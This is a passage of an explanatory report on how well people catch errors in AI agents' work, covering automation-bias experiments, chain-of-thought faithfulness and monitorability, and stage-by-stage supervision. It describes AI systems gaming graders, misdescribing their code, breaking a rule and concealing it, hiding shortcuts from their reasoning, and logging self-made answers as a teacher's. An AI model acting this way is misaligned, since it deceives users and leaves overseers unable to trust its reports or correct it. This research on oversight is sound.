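A step may also become less reliable because it is part of a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments that compared two open reasoning models' accuracy on the same first steps in a short task and in one twice as long. Accuracy was lower in the longer task every time. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists that the model had to look things up in. Measurements from short tasks will therefore tend to overstate how reliable long chains are.

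Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so 50 percent becomes 25 percent. This model fit the data well, which suggested to him that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Zhao reports that Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in 2026 that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

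Zhao replies that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show this. Suppose each step fails 1 percent of the time in half of the tasks and 10 percent of the time in the other half. Across all tasks, 5.5 percent of runs fail at the first step. After 20 steps, most runs of the harder tasks have failed, so only 2.2 percent of the surviving runs fail at the next step. The average failure rate falls even though the rate within each task stays the same.

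### Where errors enter long runs

Reading transcripts shows more directly where runs go wrong. Wang and colleagues took their 95 failed runs from two public collections, mostly of agents answering research questions. For each run, a separate copy of Claude read the whole transcript and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

The median fault came 18 percent of the way through the run, or around step 4 of a 20-step run. In 42 percent of runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. Humans had marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs. In 37 of these, Claude placed the origin earlier, usually because the marked step acted on a wrong assumption already in the plan. A person who reviews only the last part of a transcript would usually miss where the error began.

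In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88 percent of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of all runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the problem came back in another form.

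These percentages probably overstate how easily a reader could have caught the errors, because every run in the sample had failed and a contradiction is easier to spot when the reader knows something went wrong. No human has yet checked Claude's annotations against a second reading, although its choice of step was within one step of the human label in 59 percent of cases. The sample also can't show how often successful-looking results conceal errors, since it contains only failures, 23 of which produced no answer. Still, the evidence against many of these errors appeared in the steps but not in the final answer, so a person who received only the answer could not have seen it.

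### What a passed check is worth

Suppose 20 percent of an agent's results are wrong. A check passes every right result, but also 70 percent of the wrong ones. Someone then looks at the steps behind the results that passed and catches 80 percent of the remaining errors, without rejecting anything that is right. Out of 1,000 results:

| Stage | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
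| Before any check | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| After passing the check | 800 | 140 | 14.9% |
| After a look at the steps | 800 | 28 | 3.4% |

About one in seven of the results that pass this check are wrong, even though it stops 60 bad results and never rejects good work. For any check that never rejects good work, if a share q of all results is wrong and a share m of the wrong ones pass, then qm/(qm + 1 − q) of the passed results are wrong. When every wrong result passes, m is 1 and the share is still q. The manager with the duplicated customers was in this position, so the match with the ledger should not have changed her confidence in the count.

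Even a weak check looks good when the agent is more reliable. If only 2 percent of results are wrong before the check, the same check leaves 1.4 percent wrong among those that pass. That low error rate is mostly due to the agent, so it will rise if someone gives the agent work it does less well, even though the check keeps passing results as before.

Running the same check twice may add nothing, because the 140 wrong results that passed the first time can pass again for the same reason. A reader who opens the transcript only to confirm that the totals match is repeating the check. Reading the steps cuts the share of wrong results so sharply in this example because it can reveal problems that the check cannot, such as a duplicate customer or a dummy key.

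## How often do people catch the errors when they check?

The last example assumed that a person who looks at the steps catches 80 percent of the errors that an automatic check has missed. When researchers plant errors in AI output, people usually catch far fewer. In a recent experiment, programmers caught 39 percent. At that rate, 85 of the 140 wrong results in the example would get past the person instead of 28, and 9.6 percent of the accepted results would be wrong instead of 3.4 percent.

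Psychologists call such failures automation bias and have studied them since the 1990s, at first in aircraft cockpits. The term means giving a machine's recommendation more weight than it deserves, sometimes over one's own correct judgment. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she reports a tumour that isn't there because the software marked the spot, and an error of omission if she misses a real one because the software marked nothing.

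Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output that one could have rejected, so it doesn't cover a patient who takes a wrong dose that no layperson could have questioned. Underreliance means ignoring output that is right. To measure either, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong and how often people get the same tasks wrong without AI. Some of the experiments lack the comparison with people working without AI.

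### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people an AI coding agent and six short Python programming tasks, such as totalling each member's charges and refunds. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For another two, it made a blatant mistake that caused the automatic checks to fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. The code for the remaining two contained a silent defect, a mistake that the checks did not catch. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

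Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a known result (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after a failure as after a success.

People caught some mistakes far more often than others. In the billing task, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. In a task that merged overlapping class times, the agent also merged classes that ran back to back, because it had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Only 1 of 12 people fixed that. Confidence hardly differed between the tasks. The 39 percent is an average over six mistakes the researchers chose, so a different six could have produced a very different figure.

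Participants who rated themselves as beginners at Python fixed 16.7 percent of the silent defects, compared with 39.1 percent for intermediate programmers and 57.1 percent for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that knowing the subject helps more with checking than knowing the tool does, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

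People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect. They were also not typing for 62 percent of the time on tasks where they caught it, compared with 42.5 percent where they missed it, which would fit with more reading and thinking.

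### Where the checking broke down

Few participants simply accepted the passing result. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
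| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by inspecting and editing the code without going through these stages.

Most of the 43 failures happened early. In 29 of them, participants relied on the required checks alone or did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Neither approach would necessarily have revealed the missing refunds. A better test was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero, but a person has to suspect a problem with refunds before thinking to try it. One participant ran the test cases and the required checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

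In five other failures, participants tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect. In five more, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant. The last four participants recognised the problem but failed to fix it.

Nearly all of these people already checked their work, so telling them to check would have done little. They completed two rounds of three tasks, and between rounds they learned how their first solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8 to 51.4 percent, although they did extra checking in about 92 percent of cases in both rounds. In the second round, they chose more relevant tests and were better at recognising the defect when a test exposed it. One participant said the results made them suspect that there might be a trap in the questions. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and few people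 at work get such prompt feedback on errors in code they have approved.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but the evidence is weak. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) in tasks that came right after one with a blatant mistake. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1 percent). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure prompted closer scrutiny, which faded after one success. But participants had fixed about 39 percent of the silent defects that came before any blatant mistake in the same round. If the extra scrutiny had only faded, the rate should have returned to about 39 percent instead of falling to 9. The 9.1 percent figure also comes from only six people.

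Nobody in the study wrote the six functions without the agent, so the study can't show whether participants would have left fewer defects in code they wrote themselves.

### An average that hides lost corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without AI assistance. In the study, 416 paid raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. At least three people rated each question under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

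Judging by overall accuracy, assistance made little difference. Without help, the human answer was right for 62.5 percent of the questions. Human accuracy was 61.7 percent when raters saw up to three candidate answers from the AI model Sonnet, each with a short rationale. It was 64.5 percent when the model Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

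Shi and colleagues also looked separately at the questions that each model got right and wrong when it worked alone. Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. For every 1,000 questions, their results work out roughly as follows:

| Correct human answers | When Sonnet was right (653) | When Sonnet was wrong (347) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

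Human accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, which means people corrected 44 percent fewer of the model's errors. It rose by 7.3 percentage points on the questions that Sonnet got right. There were almost twice as many of those, so the gains nearly made up for the losses. With Gemini's subtasks, human accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent on the questions that Gemini got wrong, but it rose by 11.5 points on the others, enough to raise overall accuracy by 2 points.

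If a company employs these raters to catch the model's mistakes, they help only when the model is wrong. A manager who watched the total would hardly see it change while the raters became much less useful.

Seeing alternatives did little to help people reject the model's top answer when it was wrong. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidate answers and hid the model's ranking. When the top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked an answer from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on a lie-detection test and 16 percent on a test of which replies people preferred. Picking at random from three candidates would have been right a third of the time. Either the rationales steered raters towards the model's top answer, or the raters found the same wrong answer appealing for their own reasons.

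The subtasks were meant to give people the parts of a question that the model was unsure of, but the model left them very few. On a test of cultural knowledge, it filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it left none blank, so the raters were mostly reviewing a completed form. The system measured the model's confidence by asking it the same thing several times and counting how often the answers agreed. If the model made the same error every time, the system would treat the error as a confident answer and show it to the rater already filled in.

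Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, not as evidence that assistance caused the drop. Their records don't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, and the groups sometimes differed greatly in size. On the test of unsafe plans, for example, 11 people provided all the unassisted ratings and 43 worked with subtasks. The split between right and wrong is also based on the answer the model gave alone, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On two of the eight tests, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted raters.

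Small flaws in the data can change the result of such comparisons. One test initially had about seven unassisted ratings per question but only about three assisted ones. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the imbalance reversed the apparent effect of assistance until Shi and colleagues removed the extra ratings.

### Adopting a wrong answer

Randomised experiments give better evidence that wrong advice causes errors. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Some participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random subset of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

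In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked alone got 45.8 percent of the questions right. The 238 people with access to the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who worked alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

Participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of the questions. When they did and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same tempting answer without it. Those who found a question hard may also have been more likely to ask for help. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm, since it covers everyone in both groups and accounts for the errors people make alone.

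Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator for part of a problem while still doing the reasoning. Their results show that people adopted wrong answers but provide less evidence of how much thought people gave those answers. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would have typed the same number as someone who just copied the answer.

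In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent among participants who had neither payment nor feedback. This difference may overstate how much overreliance fell, because payment and feedback also raised accuracy on a question that participants answered alone, from 42.4 to 64.2 percent. Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose less, from 30.7 to 45.5 percent. Compared with having no chatbot, having a wrong one therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points without payment and feedback and 19 points with them. This comparison is rough because each person answered just one question alone.

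People with more trust in AI followed wrong answers more often in the first experiment, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed them less often. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know, even when they have an incentive to be accurate. The AI in that study was almost always wrong, and the effect may differ when its advice is usually right.

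### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

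Physicians with the error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. These scores cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. But using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the physicians consulted it.

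The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline without AI, and wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below it. Non-specialists and junior trainees also agree with wrong AI output more often, which fits the programmers' results.

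The physicians' training evidently didn't make them immune, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken the course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer version of ChatGPT, found that cues about the reliability of each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

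### What people report about their own checking

Surveys cover many more kinds of work than these experiments, but they don't test whether people catch errors. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they used AI. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who had more confidence in their own abilities reported more.

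The programming experiment gives a reason to be careful with such answers. Participants rated how thoroughly they had checked each task. When they gave a task a higher rating than they usually gave, they had usually spent more time and run more tests. But participants who gave higher ratings overall had not checked significantly more than those who gave lower ones. People may therefore know when they have checked less carefully than usual without knowing how careful they are compared with others.

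In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people spend about 15 minutes with an AI system for reviewing research literature, which required them to approve its work at several points. Afterwards, 35 percent expressed high trust in its summaries without additional human checking. People can approve work without checking it, so a record of approvals is evidence only that they had the chance to check.

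### The comparison with working alone

People also make many errors without AI. In the complementarity study, unassisted raters got 37.5 percent of the questions wrong. Of the questions Sonnet got wrong, they answered little more than a third correctly. To judge overreliance fairly, we have to compare the errors people adopt from an AI with the errors it helps them avoid.

In medicine, AI support can bring substantial benefits. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. It did so without lowering specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients,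 AI support raised the share in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

Results in other fields are also mostly positive when people using AI are compared with people working alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people with AI outperformed people without it in 85 percent of studies. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

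Underreliance can also cause that shortfall. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access would probably have done better if they had followed its advice more often.

Assistance raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right often enough. Let *a* be the share of questions it gets right, *G* the gain in human accuracy on those questions and *L* the loss on the rest. Overall accuracy then changes by *aG* − (1 − *a*)*L*, so assistance breaks even when *a* = *L*/(*L* + *G*). In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, *G* was 25.2 percentage points and *L* was 14.3, so the break-even point was 36 percent. A chatbot that was wrong half the time still raised average accuracy from 45.8 to about 51 percent.

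The same calculation gives a break-even point of 69 percent for Sonnet's candidate answers and 56 percent for Gemini's subtasks. Sonnet was right on 65 percent of the questions and Gemini on 63 percent, which explains why total accuracy fell slightly with Sonnet's help and rose slightly with Gemini's. The formula assumes that people react to advice the same way however reliable it is. If they check a better model less, their accuracy will fall further on the questions it gets wrong, although there will be fewer of those.

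Overall accuracy also treats every error as equally serious. In one set of questions in the complementarity study, raters judged whether detailed plans by AI agents were safe. Assistance made them better at approving safe plans, but the share of unsafe plans they missed rose from 10.3 percent to 18.8 percent with candidate answers and to 15.1 percent with subtasks. If an unsafe plan could destroy a company's records and a false alarm wastes ten minutes, assistance can do more harm than good even when overall accuracy goes up.

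## Does seeing the AI's steps restore understanding?

People who miss errors in finished work might catch more of them if the AI showed how it reached the result. The labour official could ask to see this, and the AI might show her any of four things. A log of actions records what the agent did, such as the files it opened and the code it ran. Visible reasoning is the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. An explanation written afterwards is the model's account of its method. Intermediate products are things the agent made along the way, such as a plan or a cleaned table.

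Each would tell her something different about the flaws described earlier, where the agent counted 100 untraced trainees as employed or matched trainees with other people's job records:

| What she sees | The untraced 100 | Other options | The mismatched records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log of actions | In the code, if she can read it | Only those the agent ran | In the commands that sort and join the files |
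| Visible reasoning | If the model put the choice into words | Those the model wrote about | Only if the model noticed the problem |
| Explanation written afterwards | If the model included it | Those it mentions, tried or not | Very unlikely |
| Intermediate products | As blank cells, if the table still has them | None, unless a plan lists them | By comparing a few rows with the original files |

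The log and the cleaned table are the better evidence of what happened, but they don't include reasons. For those she needs the two kinds of text, which the model writes and which may be wrong or incomplete. She would learn most by checking the text against the log and the table. For example, she could read that the agent "matched the files by trainee" and then look up five trainees.

Users may not get to choose whether they see the AI's steps. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what AI companies offered in May and found that OpenAI gave users only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic could return the full reasoning, a summary or neither, and its Fable and Mythos models returned neither by default. When Google replaced the full text with summaries in one of its tools, a user complained in *Massive Regression*, "I can no longer correct the wrong assumptions".

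### Accounts that differ from the work

An explanation that a model writes afterwards can sound sincere and still describe a method the model didn't use. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of a small Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

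That mismatch is harmless because the sum is right either way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes one that mattered. The blogger gave Claude Fable 5.2 programming tasks that tempt models to cheat, and automatic graders marked some of its solutions as cheating. After reading the model's descriptions of those solutions, peralice at first thought the graders were wrong. But the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from the code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. peralice calls the work very tentative, but comparing the descriptions with the code showed that they had misled an attentive reader.

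A model's visible reasoning can reveal problems that its answer hides. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that converted currencies. The instructions printed in the post told it to leave all arithmetic to a calculation tool, to stop if a tool seemed broken, and to explain how it had calculated the result. When a tool responded unexpectedly, the model noted in its reasoning the rule that applied and a way to comply with it. It then broke the rule and concealed this from the user. A user who saw only the answer would have seen a breakdown of the fee and the exchange rate, with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

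But the reasoning can leave things out too. The usual test is to add a hint to a question and look at the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. Faithful reasoning, which reflects what actually produced the answer, should mention the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and the test covers only one kind of influence, but readers of those transcripts would usually have missed the reason for the answer.

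### How training can empty the reasoning

Training can make such omissions more common, as a case Google published in October shows. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised the model for taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended, and the penalty accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well.

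Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

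Someone who tracked shortcuts by counting those words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. A transcript that mentioned no shortcut also became weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken one. Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 20 percent of tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. By the earlier formula for passed checks, 2.7 percent of the transcripts that mention no shortcut would hide one at the start of training, and 8.3 percent at the end. The reasoning was still well worth reading at the end, because it disclosed 64 percent of the shortcuts.

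*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*. OpenAI had similar accidents with several released models and found no clear loss of information, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. So the damage seems to depend on how strong the pressure is and what it punishes.

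Rewarding only the answer may not fully protect the reasoning. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a small model solved puzzles and lost reward whenever a certain word appeared in its answer. Because the answer builds on the reasoning, reasoning that avoids the word makes an answer without it more likely, and training can then reinforce that reasoning too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause, a reward that fails to capture what the developers wanted.

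### Reasoning that is never written down

A model may also do part of the work without writing anything. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well models reason without written steps and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Unwritten reasoning improved as the base model, the version that exists before any further training, got better at predicting text, as measured by lower perplexity. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning.

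Wang, Low and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are imperfect stand-ins for what a reader could learn, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI attributes the growth of this ability in GPT-6 Astra to greater capability and not to the model's architecture. If that is right, developers can't restore the missing text by going back to an older architecture.

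Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The earlier models in the tests solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most.

This need not be deceptive. A bookkeeper who adds up a short column in her head leaves no working either. But if a model can do 40 minutes' worth of thinking without writing it down, it could easily decide that a blank record means "employed", which takes far less thought, without mentioning the choice or the alternatives.

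*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by a large group of AI researchers, described reading models' visible reasoning as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report for the UK AI Security Institute that visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of what models do, and that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

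Seeing the AI's steps is still much better than not seeing them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a monitor that read the reasoning did far better than one that was given only actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning revealed more. In *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI study, a weaker model could usefully monitor a stronger one by reading its reasoning.

The monitors in this research are mostly other AI models looking for misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work, including that the monitor catches the harm. The labour official needs to learn from the text that blanks were counted as employed, which isn't misbehaviour and so isn't the kind of problem these monitors look for. A high monitoring score therefore doesn't show that a person could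 learn from the same text which assumptions a result rests on.

### When explanations help people check

Even if the account is accurate, the official still has to use it, and an explanation can also persuade her that she doesn't need to check.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results. Adding explanations didn't improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

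Two years later, Vasconcelos and colleagues found conditions in which explanations help. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and tested this in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, but not when it was easy. Following a suggested route through a hard maze is much less work than solving it, whereas in an easy maze the explanation saves almost no work. Overreliance also depended on how difficult the explanation was and how much money people could earn.

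Fok and Weld generalize this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A maze solution is unusually easy to verify, because anyone can see whether a route runs into a wall. Highlighting the word "charming" in a film review shows what an AI may have relied on, but the reader still has to read the review to find out whether it was positive.

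*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations of the kind chatbots write made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, which fits the earlier results with pre-filled subtasks. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Both features give the reader something specific to check. But better models will probably contradict themselves less when they are wrong, so readers will have fewer contradictions to notice.

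If the official reads "Of 1,000 trainees, 100 could not be traced, and I counted them as employed," she knows what to look up and has reason to doubt the 8 points before she checks anything. "We compared participants with similar non-participants using standard methods" could be just as true, but she can only take it on trust.

These experiments counted how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Their main results don't show whether explanations helped people understand how the AI reached an answer. An explanation could fail to reduce overreliance on one question but still teach the reader something useful for the next, or it could reduce overreliance without teaching the reader anything useful.

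### Too much to read

A complete record avoids omissions, but it can take hours to read. 凤凰网 mentions reasoning texts that run to tens of thousands of words. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for reading prose, 30,000 words take a little over two hours. Code and tool output take longer to read than prose, and reading to find mistakes takes longer still. The official's agent needed only a few minutes to do the job, and a competent analyst might have finished it in an afternoon.

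She could read a random sample, but if one step in 200 is wrong and she reads 20, she has a 10 percent chance of seeing it. She would do better to start at the beginning, because in the 95 failed agent runs described earlier, the median fault came 18 percent of the way in. The first 5,400 words of a 30,000-word transcript, about 23 minutes' reading, would therefore contain the origin of the failure about half the time. She would still have to recognise it, and if nobody knew the run had failed, she would not know there was a fault to look for.

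Or she could have another model summarise the record, but then she would again be relying on a finished result. Liu and Liu's note-taking model left the risk out of its notes in all 24 cases, and the untraced trainees are the sort of detail that a summary of a successful analysis would drop.

### Stages and handovers

Another approach is to break the work into stages, each with a product short enough to read. In the simplest version, the user approves a plan before work starts. Kadir, Liow and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-to-App*, studied a system with more stages, which plans, builds and checks a classroom app that a teacher describes in ordinary language. They traced what happened to requests at each stage in six attempts from three accounts at a workshop.

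The system first expanded each request into a specification of 11,000 to 12,000 characters, of which the teacher's own words made up between 2.0 and 7.5 percent. Most of the rest was useful, such as rules on storage and accessibility. But later stages replaced what was particular about the requests with something generic. One went like this:

| Stage | What the records contain |
| --- | --- |
| Teacher's request | A companion for critical thinking that deals fairly with plagiarism and AI use through individual dialogue |
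| Type of app assigned | Retrieval practice |
| App produced | Flashcards, with AI generation switched off |
| Reviewing stage | Material could not be read, manual review requested, approval not recommended |
| Package and security check | Passed, with 95 against a minimum of 60 |

The score of 95 covered the package and its security, not critical thinking. A second request was for a five-part workflow in which the AI would question pupils' assumptions without giving answers. The result was a generic sequence of hints, which also scored 95 despite the same reservations at the reviewing stage.

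The log was also misleading. Entries reading "clarification answered" suggested that a teacher had settled some ambiguity, but the system had produced the answers itself, almost immediately after the request. A reviewer who relied on the log would have credited the teacher with the system's decisions.

In the third account, a science teacher made four attempts and got no usable app. The error labels named parts of the software package and didn't correspond to anything a science teacher could change. When the teacher submitted the same revised request twice, word for word, the system extracted different requirements each time.

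Kadir and colleagues conclude that "decomposition does not make handoffs accountable". They want the person who made a request to be able to see which stage changed it, know what each check covered, and object in the language of her own field. Six attempts are too few to show how often such changes happen. The analyst also belonged to a team that included the system's developers, and nobody ran the finished apps or recorded what the teachers noticed. Still, the change from dialogue to flashcards is plain when the request and the app are compared, and no stage had the job of comparing them.

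### Rewarding sound steps

Developers can train models to take good steps, as an alternative to reading the steps afterward. Ought, a nonprofit AI research lab, argued for this in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Most machine learning rewards a system for its final results, but Ought wanted to build systems from steps that people understand and to supervise those steps. It argued partly that the results of many important decisions arrive too late, or are too hard to measure, to train on. For example, a city can't wait ten years to learn whether its advice on employment was good. A system rewarded for results may also learn to improve the measurement instead of the thing measured.

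Later in 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on the steps, using school math word problems. Both led to similar numbers of right answers, but getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps or a learned imitation of it. With their best method, the share of right answers that rested on faulty reasoning fell from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

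In OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems and about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. They trained a model to estimate the probability that each step was right, then multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. Another model produced up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the scorer picked one. Its pick had the right answer for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for a scorer trained only on final answers.

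Rewarding each step didn't become the main way to train reasoning models. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried step-by-step rewards for R1 without success. Outside mathematics, it is hard to define a single step and harder to judge whether an intermediate step is right. A model can also learn to exploit whatever judges the steps. DeepSeek instead trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers, which a program could check easily.

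Developers now also have a reason not to grade the reasoning during training. *CoT Monitoring* found that when OpenAI added a light check on the reasoning to the training reward, models became more capable and better behaved. Under heavier pressure, they kept misbehaving but learned to leave their intentions out of the text. Rewarding correct algebra is fairly safe because a grader can check each line from the text. But the text doesn't show a grader whether a model has disclosed everything that influenced its answer, so rewarding reasoning for looking honest may improve only its appearance.

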